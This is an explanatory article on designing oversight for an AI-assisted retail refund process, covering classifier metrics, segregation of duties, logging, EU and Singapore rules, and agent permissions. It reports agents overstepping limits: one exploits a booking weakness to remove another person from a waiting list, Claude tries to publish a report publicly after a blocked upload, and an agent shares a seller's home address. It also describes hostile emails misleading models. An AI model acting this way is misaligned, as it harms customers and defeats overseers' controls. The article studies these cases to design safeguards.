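A confusion table compares the labels a classifier chose with the correct ones. Suppose 8 of a day's 400 refund requests are fraudulent, and the classifier misses 2 of them and flags 12 legitimate ones.

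| | Labelled possible fraud | Labelled honest |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 6 | 2 |
| Honest | 12 | 380 |

The classifier labels 386 of the 400 requests correctly, so its accuracy is 96.5%. But a program that labelled every request honest would get 392 right, or 98%, and would never catch a fraud. Honest requests outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so they almost entirely determine the accuracy figure.

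Recall and precision are more informative here. The classifier's recall, the share of frauds it catches, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent, is 6 out of 18, or 33%. The support manager needs both figures because a classifier could reach 100% recall by flagging everything, and staff would then have to investigate all 400 requests.

One day of results isn't enough to judge the classifier. With only 8 frauds, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 35% to 97%. After 30 days and 240 frauds, it would narrow to 75% plus or minus five to six points.

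The retailer also can't count the frauds it missed unless someone investigates requests that the classifier labelled honest. If staff investigate a random 50 of those 382 requests each day, they will find a missed fraud about once every four days.

Drafts need a different test, in which a checker compares each fact with the records and then looks for missing facts. To test approval, the retailer plants errors and counts how many the supervisor misses and how many correct proposals she refuses.

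The main measure for a log is completeness. If the payment provider issued 280 refunds yesterday and the log contains 277, the log is 98.9% complete, and someone has to find out why the other three are missing. Averaging this figure with the classifier's recall would not produce a useful number.

### How a wrong label misleads later steps

Suppose a customer claims that a $1,200 coffee machine arrived broken and sends a photo copied from someone else's online review. The classifier labels the claim "damaged" instead of "possible fraud".

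Because the claim is classified as a damaged item, the software retrieves only the photo and the policy clause on damage. If it had been classified as possible fraud, the software would also have retrieved the customer's earlier claims, including four from this year. The eligibility step finds that the policy covers damage, and the model drafts an apology. The supervisor approves the refund because the photo, clause and reply are consistent. Every step after classification was carried out correctly with the information available.

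The retailer can make later steps less dependent on the label. For example, the approval screen could show earlier claims for every expensive order, whatever its label, and the retailer could also run the fraud check on a few requests chosen at random.

Storing the label separately from the draft also helps staff find the cause of a mistake. Suppose the classifier picks the right label for 95% of requests, and the drafting model writes a correct reply 97% of the time when the label is right but only 20% of the time when it is wrong. Of 400 drafts, 380 would start from a right label, and about 11 of those would be wrong. The other 20 would start from a wrong label, and 16 of those would be wrong.

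The classifier caused more than half of the 27 bad drafts, but someone who looked only at the drafts might replace the drafting model. If the retailer used one model for both jobs and stored only the reply, it could not tell classification errors from drafting errors.

### Segregation of duties

Accountants have long divided work for a different reason, which is to guard against theft and error. An employee who can both add suppliers and pay them can invent a supplier and pay himself. If he also keeps the books, he can hide the theft. Under segregation of duties, different people authorise a payment, make it, record it and check it. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to notice an honest mistake.

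The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sets the internal control standards for federal agencies. The current edition, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), places segregation of duties under its principle on designing control activities. The edition took effect with fiscal year 2026, according to GAO's *The Green Book*.

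The new edition emphasises preventive controls, which stop wrong payments before they go out. In the refund process, approval is preventive, while the log only helps staff detect mistakes afterwards. The retailer still needs the log to check whether approval is preventing wrong payments.

The standards don't apply to retailers, and accountants developed segregation of duties for people. A model gains nothing from a false refund, so the main worries are mistakes and hostile emails. Separation helps with both, because each function needs different permissions:

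- The classifier has to read the email and write one field.
- The drafting model needs the policy and the order details, but no power to release anything.
- The supervisor must be able to see all the evidence and release one proposal.
- The logging program only has to add entries.

If a hostile email misleads a classifier that can only assign labels, the worst immediate result is a wrong label. If the same model could also approve refunds and write the log, one email could produce a wrong label, a refund and a log entry showing that everything was in order.

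An actor is also badly placed to vouch for its own change, because whatever misled it the first time will probably mislead it again.

The rule can apply to each case instead of each job. A clerk could propose refunds in the morning and approve her colleagues' proposals in the afternoon, as long as she never approves her own. This makes separation practical for small teams, but the software has to record who proposed what.

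### The Clark-Wilson model

In April 1987, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed turning such commercial practices into rules for computer systems. They argued that security research had favoured confidentiality, which the military wanted, over integrity (keeping data correct). NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a workshop held that October, describes their policy as based on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

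Users can change protected data only through approved procedures, called well-formed transactions, which take the data from one valid state to another. Before running a procedure, the system checks a list of which users may run which procedures on which data. Other procedures verify that the data is still consistent, for instance that the books balance.

Clark and Wilson treated outside input as untrusted until a procedure had validated it. They also required each procedure to log enough information for someone to reconstruct what had happened.

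Under the model, someone has to certify that each procedure works correctly, and that person may not run it. Otherwise a programmer could certify a payment procedure that secretly sends him money, and then use it.

The retailer's protected data would include the total refunded on each order. Only the payment program could change this total, and only after checking that an approval exists, that nobody has already refunded the item, and that the amount doesn't exceed the original payment. The finance manager could certify the program after testing it, but would then have no login for issuing refunds.

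A language model is hard to treat as an approved procedure because its behaviour can vary, and certification depends on being able to examine a procedure and rely on it to behave the same way tomorrow. The retailer should therefore treat the model's output as untrusted input, like the customer's email. The model can propose a $95 refund, but the payment program has to check the proposal.

A system can break the Clark-Wilson rules and still be well designed. Nash and Poland examine a widely used commercial product that protects financial transactions and show that it enforces a sensible integrity policy, including separation of duty, yet fails to meet the rules. Someone mapping a workflow can use the model to find good questions without treating every departure from it as a fault.

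### When a label is already the decision

The word "decision" has a broader meaning in European data protection law than in the map. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

A court had to apply this to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data the company held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

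The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan.

SCHUFA's interpretation, that the score was only a preparatory act, would also have left OQ unable to get an explanation of it. SCHUFA wouldn't have had to give one, and the bank couldn't have, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, with safeguards in each case.

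The retailer's fraud label could become a decision in the same way. If staff refuse nearly every request that the classifier flags, about 12 honest customers a day lose their refunds because of the label. Losing $60 may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The argument for applying it would be stronger if the retailer also closed customers' accounts because of the label or shared the label with other shops.

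Whatever the law requires, the mapper should find out how often staff disagree with the classifier's label. If they agree 97% of the time, the classifier may be very accurate, or staff may be accepting its labels without checking them. Planting a few wrong labels would help tell these explanations apart.

### Procedural and preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those intended for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or performs a preparatory task.

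The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains where these exemptions end. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for and detecting exact duplicates are narrow procedural tasks. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" doesn't qualify, because it involves a value judgement. A system that shows an official the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome for a specific case is not.

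By this reasoning, labelling an email "written in French" would be procedural, but labelling it "possible fraud" would not. Both are classification, so a function's name doesn't show how much influence it has.

A company also can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into small parts. If the parts together materially influence a decision about someone, the European Commission would assess them as one system, and this includes agents that work through linked actions. Adding a human approver doesn't make a system exempt either, though the person's role can help show that the system's task is only preparatory. A system with a listed use is never exempt if it profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability or behaviour.

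The Commission issued the draft on 19 May 2026. The final guidelines won't be binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use them as a benchmark.

Handling kettle refunds isn't an Annex III use, so the retailer's classifier probably isn't high-risk. This could change if the retailer also used it to decide which customers may buy on credit. The Act has an exception for detecting fraud, but DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission interprets it as covering only systems whose main intended purpose is fraud detection.

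### What belongs in a log

A log entry should let someone who wasn't there work out what happened. For the broken toaster, where the supervisor reduced the refund from $95 to $90, the payment entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 2 June, 14:06:31 |
| Case and step | Ticket 5512, step 8, pay |
| Actor and authority | Payment program, using a token limited to refunds |
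| What it read | Approval 301 for $90.00; no earlier refunds |
| What it changed | Total refunded on the order, from $0 to $90.00 |
| Result | The payment provider's confirmation number |
| Versions | Payment program 4.2; refund policy of 1 March |

When a model performs a step, the log entry also needs the model's version, instructions and exact output. The log should not copy every record, because that would store a customer's home address in one more place. The entry can refer to the order instead, provided the order database keeps old versions.

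An actor must not write the log of its own actions. One way to keep logging separate is to put a small program, called a gateway, between the agent and the other systems. The gateway records each request before passing it on, then records the response. The agent must have no other route to those systems, or the log will be incomplete.

The actor also must not be able to edit the log. A dishonest employee could delete the entry for a false refund, and an agent could do similar damage without intending to hide anything. If asked to fix a mismatch between the log and the order database, it might change the log to match the database.

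Software can make tampering visible by giving each entry a hash, a short string calculated from its contents. The calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry *n* = *H*(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here *H* is a function for which finding two inputs with the same output is practically impossible. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the retailer should send the latest one to a separate system every night. Hashes can't reveal an event that never entered the log, so staff still need to compare the log with the payment provider's records.

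A log of the requests an agent sent shows what it did and in what sequence. The agent's own account of its work, such as the PocketOS agent's confession, can't replace that log, because a model can write "I checked the order before issuing the refund" whether or not it opened the order. The retailer can keep the agent's explanation, but should label it as a statement and store it apart from the log.

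Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but the European Union has postponed it to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. For high-risk systems connected with regulated products under Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028.

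The retailer probably doesn't fall under Article 12, but it still needs a log to investigate its own mistakes. Copying Article 12's wording into a contract with a software supplier wouldn't be enough, because the article doesn't require that the actor be unable to edit the record.

### Delay, cost and lost context

Keeping the functions apart costs money because each one needs its own permissions and tests. It can also delay requests, which may get stuck at any handover. Most of the delay comes from human approval, because programs can pass on a label or a draft almost immediately, and logging adds very little to the customer's wait. The delay therefore depends mainly on which steps need a person's approval.

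Classification and drafting are the easiest functions to combine, because one model can read the email once and return both a label and a reply. The software should still store the two separately so that staff can test each one. Combining approval with drafting saves more time, but it removes the independent check on the reply.

In a shop with one employee on duty, nobody else may be available to approve her refunds. The owner could instead compare the log with the payment provider's statement every Friday. This check is weaker than approval because it happens after the money has gone, so the shop would also need a low limit on each refund.

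Dividing the work can also lose information. Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle cracked and the hot water burned her son. The classifier has five reasons to choose from and picks "damaged". If the drafting model receives only that label, its reply will apologise for the kettle and offer $60. The rule that staff must answer messages about injuries won't help, because it depends on the classifier detecting the injury.

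The retailer could add labels for injuries and for emails with more than one problem, and pass on the full email with the label. However, the full email may contain hidden instructions, which a label from a fixed list can't carry. A reasonable compromise is to give the full email only to functions that propose or review, and to give the payment program only the order number, the amount and the approval.

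### When one model fills several roles

A diagram can show classification, drafting, approval and logging as four separate boxes even when the same model performs all four with a different set of instructions for each. The four functions then share many weaknesses.

Suppose the retailer adds a second model to look for frauds that the classifier missed. The number that still get through is:

frauds missed by both = frauds × share the first model misses × share of those that the second also misses

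The classifier misses 2 of the 8 frauds each day. If the second model also misses a quarter of all frauds, and its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, it will miss a quarter of those 2, so one fraud will get through every two days on average. But if it tends to miss the same frauds as the classifier, it may miss both every day, even though it catches 75% of frauds when tested alone. The retailer should test the second model on frauds that the classifier missed. A month would provide about 60 of them, if staff could find them all.

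Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider tended to make more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even from different providers.

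In Litvak's test, several AI reviewers together caught more planted errors than the best one alone, but they all had trouble noticing when something was missing. A retailer that used several models to check for missing photos could have the same problem.

A second model can also copy a mistake it would not have made alone, as *Grounded but Not Immune* found with AI judges. The second model should therefore judge the email before it receives the first model's label.

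It is often better to add a check of another kind. A program that counts a customer's earlier claims never looks at the photo, so a convincing photo can't fool it. It will miss a first-time fraudster, but the classifier might catch him. The retailer could combine different kinds of checks like this:

| Function | Who performs it | What staff measure | A different kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
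| Classification | Model | Frauds missed and honest requests flagged | A program that counts earlier claims |
| Drafting | Model, possibly the same one | Facts that are wrong or missing | A program that compares the amount with the policy |
| Approval | Supervisor | Planted errors missed and correct proposals refused | The payment program's limit on each refund |
| Logging | Gateway | Payments missing from the log | The payment provider's statement |

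The 200 smallest refunds don't fit the approval row, because nobody approves each one. A manager has approved a rule for paying them, and the $5,000 daily cap limits the damage if the rule is wrong. Staff should record these refunds as "paid under the small-refund rule", so nobody later mistakes them for payments a supervisor examined.

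## Turning the map into permissions, and where the method fails

Once all six fields are filled in, the retailer can decide how much a model may do at each step. The retailer can let the model act alone, let it act within a limit, have it propose something for a person to approve, or not use it at that step.

### A rule for choosing the permission

The retailer first has to decide how much harm it could accept from a single fault. Suppose it could absorb a loss of $10,000, but won't accept any real risk of revealing where a customer lives. The mapper then goes down this list and stops at the first permission whose condition the step meets:

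1. Act alone: the maximum plausible harm is acceptable, given how quickly staff would notice a mistake and undo it.
2. Act within a limit: something the model can't change, such as a spending cap, a fixed list of options or withheld data, makes the harm acceptable.
3. Propose for approval: a reviewer has the evidence, time and authority to stop wrong proposals, and a test with planted errors shows that she stops enough of them.
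4. Stay out: none of the above applies.

The actor, data and system of record show what the model could reach, and therefore which harms to include in the estimate. Reversibility lowers the estimate only if someone would notice the mistake in time to undo it. If an entry is blank or doubtful, the mapper should assume the worst. A law that requires a human decision overrides the result.

The rule sets the most a model may do, and the retailer can always allow less. For example, a model could pay small refunds under a spending cap. But an ordinary program can make the same payments, and the wording of a customer's email can't influence it.

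### Why averaging the fields doesn't work

A manager might prefer to score each field from 0 (dangerous) to 10 (safe) and take the average. With these invented scores, a harmless email and an unlimited power to pay refunds come out equal:

| Step | Actor | Data | System of record | Reversibility | Harm | Reviewer evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge an email | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 7.3 |
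| Pay refunds with no cap | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 7.3 |

Nobody can unsend the acknowledgement, but that is acceptable because telling a customer that her message has arrived does almost no harm. Unlimited refunds could cost the retailer $48,000, and good logins and clear evidence wouldn't recover any of it.

Under the ordered rule, the model may send the acknowledgement on its own, but refunds need a cap or a reviewer. Taking the lowest score instead would forbid both steps. POLAR, the program that blocked legitimate returns, had much the same problem.

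Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, uses a similar method, according to IMDA. It scored each type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, including failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

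The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, which is debatable. If the agent gives an impostor a new password, another reset will lock him out, but he will still know whatever he has read. A reviewer audits a sample of the automated requests every two weeks, so a repeated mistake could continue for some time.

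### The completed refund map

The table combines the entries from earlier sections with the permission for each step. It assumes a rolling cap of $5,000 a day on refunds issued without approval and a daily check of refund amounts against the policy.

| Step | Actor and data | System of record | Undo | Maximum plausible harm | Reviewer evidence | Model's permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Store the message | Mail program creates a ticket | Mail server | R1 | 800 customers get no answer | Emails beside tickets, daily | Stay out |
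| 2. Classify it | Model reads the email, writes a reason | Ticket system | R1 | A formal complaint misses its deadline | Email beside the reason, in a sample; possible complaints the same day | Act within a limit: a fixed list, and a separate check for complaints |
| 3. Read the order | Model reads item, price and date, writes the order number | Order database | R0 for the lookup, R1 for the number | Refunds for the wrong orders | Email beside all recent orders | Act within a limit: no access to addresses |
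| 4. Decide eligibility: grant | Model reads the email, order and policy, writes "eligible" | Ticket system | R1 | $10,000 in wrong refunds | Purchase date, photo and policy clause | Act within a limit up to $50; propose above it |
| 4. Decide eligibility: refuse | The same, but writes "not eligible" | Ticket system | R1 | 800 or more customers lose money they are owed | The same, with the whole email open | Propose for approval |
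| 5. Set the amount | Model reads prices and earlier refunds, writes the amount | Ticket system | R1 | $1,400 in small overpayments | Item price, delivery charge and earlier refunds | Act within a limit up to $50; propose above it |
| 6. Draft the reply | Model reads the email, order and policy, writes a draft | Drafts folder | R1 | The same as step 9, if nobody checks the draft | The full text | Act within a limit: drafts folder only, and no drafts about injuries or threats |
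| 7. Approve | Supervisor reads the evidence, releases payment and reply | Ticket system | R3 | $48,000 in wrong refunds | Everything from steps 3 to 6 on one screen | Stay out |
| 8. Pay | Payment program moves the money | Payment provider | R3 | $10,000 for a repeated fault | Provider's record beside the approved amount, daily | Stay out |
| 9. Send the reply | Mail program sends the text | Sent-mail archive | R4 | A dangerous person learns where a customer lives | Sent text beside approved text, in a sample | Stay out |
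| 10. Close the ticket | Model changes the status | Ticket system | R1 | 400 customers wait an extra day | Tickets closed without a payment or reply, daily | Act alone |

The harm for step 5 falls from $126,000 to $1,400 because, with the daily check, a $5 error would affect only about 280 refunds before someone stopped it. The model may not approve proposals because a supervisor would have to check its approvals, and she might as well review the original proposal.

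Under these permissions, the payment program pays refunds of up to $50 without a supervisor's approval. On an ordinary day, that covers the 200 smallest refunds. The customer gets the fixed confirmation message, so nobody has to approve a reply either.

A supervisor who takes 90 seconds over each request would need 10 hours a day to approve all 400, or 5 hours to approve only the other 200. Ninety seconds is longer than the 30 seconds or so that volunteers spent on the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but a supervisor may also have to look at photos or correct amounts.

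The 5-hour figure applies only if the model proposes granting every small request. If it proposes refusing 30% of them, the supervisor has another 60 requests to review, which takes an extra hour and a half. The retailer could avoid this by granting every small request, but customers would soon notice.

Those 200 small refunds already use up the $5,000 cap. If 220 small requests arrive on a busier day, about 20 go to the supervisor and take her half an hour. The limit is worth that extra work, as long as someone has time to do it.

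### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. IMDA published the latest version, 1.5, in May and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

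The framework treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood, and lists factors for each:

- Impact depends on how much error the field can tolerate, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, the range of its actions, and whether anyone can reverse them.
- Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, exposure to outside systems, and whether another company supplies or runs the agent.

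Most of the impact factors have a counterpart on the workflow map, but most of the likelihood factors don't, because maximum plausible harm leaves out probability. The likelihood factors are still worth checking. For instance, if another company runs the agent, the retailer may not find out when that company replaces the model. IMDA doesn't give weights for the factors or a formula for combining them, so two companies could use the same list and reach different decisions.

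IMDA also distinguishes four degrees of human involvement:

| Degree | What the person does | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A supervisor checks every step of all 400 requests |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | A supervisor approves every payment and can rewrite any reply |
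| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | A supervisor approves refunds above $50 |
| Agent operates, human observes | May audit the work afterwards | Staff check the tickets that the model has closed |

These labels describe an agent's whole job, while the refund process needs different levels of supervision at different steps. A person approves large refunds but only observes tickets being closed. A company that chose one label for the entire process would supervise some steps too much or others too little.

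The framework recommends human approval at certain checkpoints. IMDA's January edition already mentioned high-stakes and irreversible actions. Version 1.5 gives editing sensitive data as an example of a high-stakes action, and permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments as examples of irreversible ones. It also includes atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and lets users set their own thresholds.

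The retailer's $50 threshold seems consistent with IMDA's framework. Applying the checkpoint for irreversible actions strictly would mean sending even an $8 refund to a supervisor, but elsewhere IMDA gives a payment "above a predefined amount" as an example of a step that needs approval.

The checkpoint for atypical actions fills a gap in the refund map, which treats every $45 claim alike. The retailer could have staff review any customer's fourth claim in a month, or claims for any product that suddenly gets twice its usual number. These reviews won't catch fraud that looks like an ordinary claim.

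The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* reports that Singapore's government is looking at how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous systems. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said that limits on AI should reflect how sensitive the data and systems are, how autonomous the AI is, how severe the harm could be, and how easily it could be remedied.

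### What agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that most agent actions are fairly harmless. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from businesses and developers whose software uses Anthropic's Claude models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

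Claude made these ratings itself, and the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy restrictions. In validation tests, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the researchers treat their figure for human involvement as an upper bound. They also couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, which may not resemble customer service.

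The researchers could judge each call only in isolation because they had no reliable way to link calls into complete tasks. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could therefore be much higher than 0.8%. If an agent makes 124 lookups and then one payment in every task, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every task sends money out of the account. Rating calls one by one also misses harm that comes from a combination of them.

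A separate part of the study looked at people using Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

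Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction. The study also can't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

### Should a person approve every action?

Anthropic argues against rules that require approval of every action, because they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. In its view, regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

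Anthropic's later data on Claude Code supports part of this argument. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. If a company asks its staff for too many approvals, they may find a way to avoid the requests altogether.

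Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in which an automated check reviewed the actions. This isn't a controlled comparison, because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm. Flagged sessions also aren't typical of all sessions, and Anthropic was promoting the automated check.

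On the other hand, approval comes before the harm, while an interruption works only if someone is watching and reacts in time. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds. The retailer's refunds go out as soon as the payment program releases them, so there is no chance to interrupt them.

Programmers can also test code before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that people may not stop approving each action as easily in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. It made the automated check the default but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

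Having a person check every request makes most sense when a company has few requests or little experience with the model. A shop with 10 refund requests a day needs 15 minutes to check them all. The larger retailer could check all 400 daily requests for the first ten working days, which would give it about 2,000 small requests with both the model's proposal and a person's decision. That would take 50 hours of extra work, but the retailer would know roughly how often the model is wrong before letting it grant small refunds.

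After that, I think the balance favours approving selected steps.

 

Selective approval can still miss problems because a reviewer sees one action at a time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that the steps before a request may already have broken a rule. Someone could also manipulate an agent into making the request through a series of steps that each look innocent.

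### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

If a customer claims $1,200 for a broken coffee machine, a supervisor reviews the claim. If she instead claims $50 for each of 24 items, the payment program sends her the same $1,200 without human review, because each claim is within the limit and the total is well below the daily cap.

The usual response is a cumulative limit. The retailer could send a customer's claims to a supervisor once her unapproved refunds reach $100 in 30 days. The payment program would have to total refunds by card and delivery address as well as by account, or she could open more accounts. A fraudster with 24 cards and 24 addresses would still stay under the limit. A lower limit would make fraud harder but would also send more honest customers' claims to the supervisor.

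The total has to include what other agents give away. A marketing agent, for example, might be allowed to send $20 vouchers to unhappy customers. It could send one for the cracked kettle while the refund model grants a full refund. Both agents would be within their permissions, but unless they check a shared record first, neither department would know that the customer had received both the voucher and the refund.

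IMDA describes a stricter form of cumulative limit at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond those bounds, and the agent never receives salaries or bank details. This is Terminal 3's own account of its system. Even if it works as described, a ceiling on the total can't by itself prevent a payment to the wrong employee.

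Information can leak through permitted steps too. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a database and send email. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent send private data to a stranger. Ordinary access control can't distinguish this from legitimate use, because it checks each action on its own, regardless of what came before.

Something similar may have happened in Canada. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that Meta's Muse agent shared a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to turn up there, without the seller's knowledge. Knowing the address and messaging a buyer are both normal parts of a sale.

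Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each action against the agent's whole path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far. A policy is a function of four inputs:

probability of a violation = *f*(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

The state of the organisation can include what other agents have done. In their example, a bank must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. If an adviser's agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trader's agent, information about the deal can reach the trader's agent even though both agents stay within their own permissions. A program that monitors only one of the agents would miss this.

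At the retailer, a rule that blocks any outgoing message once an agent has read private data would stop every reply about a refund, because the agent always reads an order first. A narrower rule would let the agent write only to the customer whose order it has read. This works for most customers, but not for the couple who share an account.

Nobody can list every forbidden sequence, because an agent with ten tools can carry out a million different sequences of six actions (10⁶). Ten tools make only 100 ordered pairs, so the retailer could check each pair and write rules for the dangerous ones. But these rules would miss longer sequences, such as when one agent copies an address into a ticket note and another emails the note the next day.

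*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual paper without experiments. The best evidence for tracking an agent's path is still Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded agent runs.

### When agents choose their own route

The refund map has ten steps in a fixed order. An agent that plans its own work may skip some, repeat others or do something that isn't on the map. The Straits Times describes an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. Someone who mapped the task as "book a class" would probably not have anticipated that removal.

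Blocking one route can also lead an agent to try another. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check stopped it. Kaptein and colleagues describe how an agent able to write code could build its own way of sending email and avoid the approved mail tool.

The most practical reply is to attach permissions to the tools. IMDA recommends blocking forbidden actions in the tool itself and building any required sequence into the software, because an agent might not follow written instructions. The retailer's payment program can reject any refund above $50 that lacks a supervisor's approval for that exact amount. The agent can then do its other steps in any order without bypassing the approval.

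Testing should cover the steps the agent takes as well as its result. On 14 October 2026, Singapore announced a starter kit for such testing. According to The Straits Times, the kit checks which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way and whether it respected its permissions. The retailer could give its agent a case in which the order lookup fails, then see what else the agent tries.

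Permissions on tools work less well for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent has a single tool that can click on anything, so the retailer has to restrict what the agent's account can do and which websites the agent can reach. Permissions also don't check whether an allowed action makes sense, so the payment program will accept a $40 refund even if it's for the wrong kettle.

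For open-ended work, such as investigating why refunds have doubled, nobody can list the steps beforehand. The mapper can still list the agent's tools and the worst use of each, but she can't say which decisions it will make.

### Keeping the map up to date

A permission rests on entries that can become wrong. IMDA suggests deciding in advance which events should lead to a review, including changes to the model or its tools, changes in the business, worse performance and new regulations. For the refund process, the list might look like this:

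| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Error rates at steps 2 to 6, and how many errors the supervisor misses |
| New refund policy | Eligibility, amounts and all fixed texts |
| New tool or wider credential | The harm at every step the agent can now reach |
| More requests | Caps, staff hours and detection time |
| New law | Steps that require a human decision |

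A busy season shows why volume belongs on the list. If the retailer gets 1,200 requests a day in December, half of them small, the $5,000 daily cap still covers only about 200. Reviewing the other 1,000 would take 25 hours of staff time a day. A manager under pressure might triple the cap to cover all the small requests, but a fault that lasted two days could cost $30,000, three times what the retailer can accept. Hiring temporary reviewers or letting customers wait would be safer.

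IMDA recommends a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining the model's instructions, and a full review for a new model. This saves work, but IMDA warns that small changes can have large effects in a complex system. Rewording one instruction might change what the model counts as "damaged". The retailer should therefore run an automatic test on old requests after every change.

Even if the model makes no mistakes on 300 old requests, its true error rate could be as high as about 1% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit), or four requests a day. Testing on old requests also can't show how customers will respond to the new arrangement.

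Some changes come from outside the retailer. If customers work out that refunds of up to $50 go through without a supervisor, more of them may claim $49. No model, policy or tool has changed, so nothing on the list would prompt a review. The retailer could watch for a rise in claims just below the threshold, but someone would have to think to look there.
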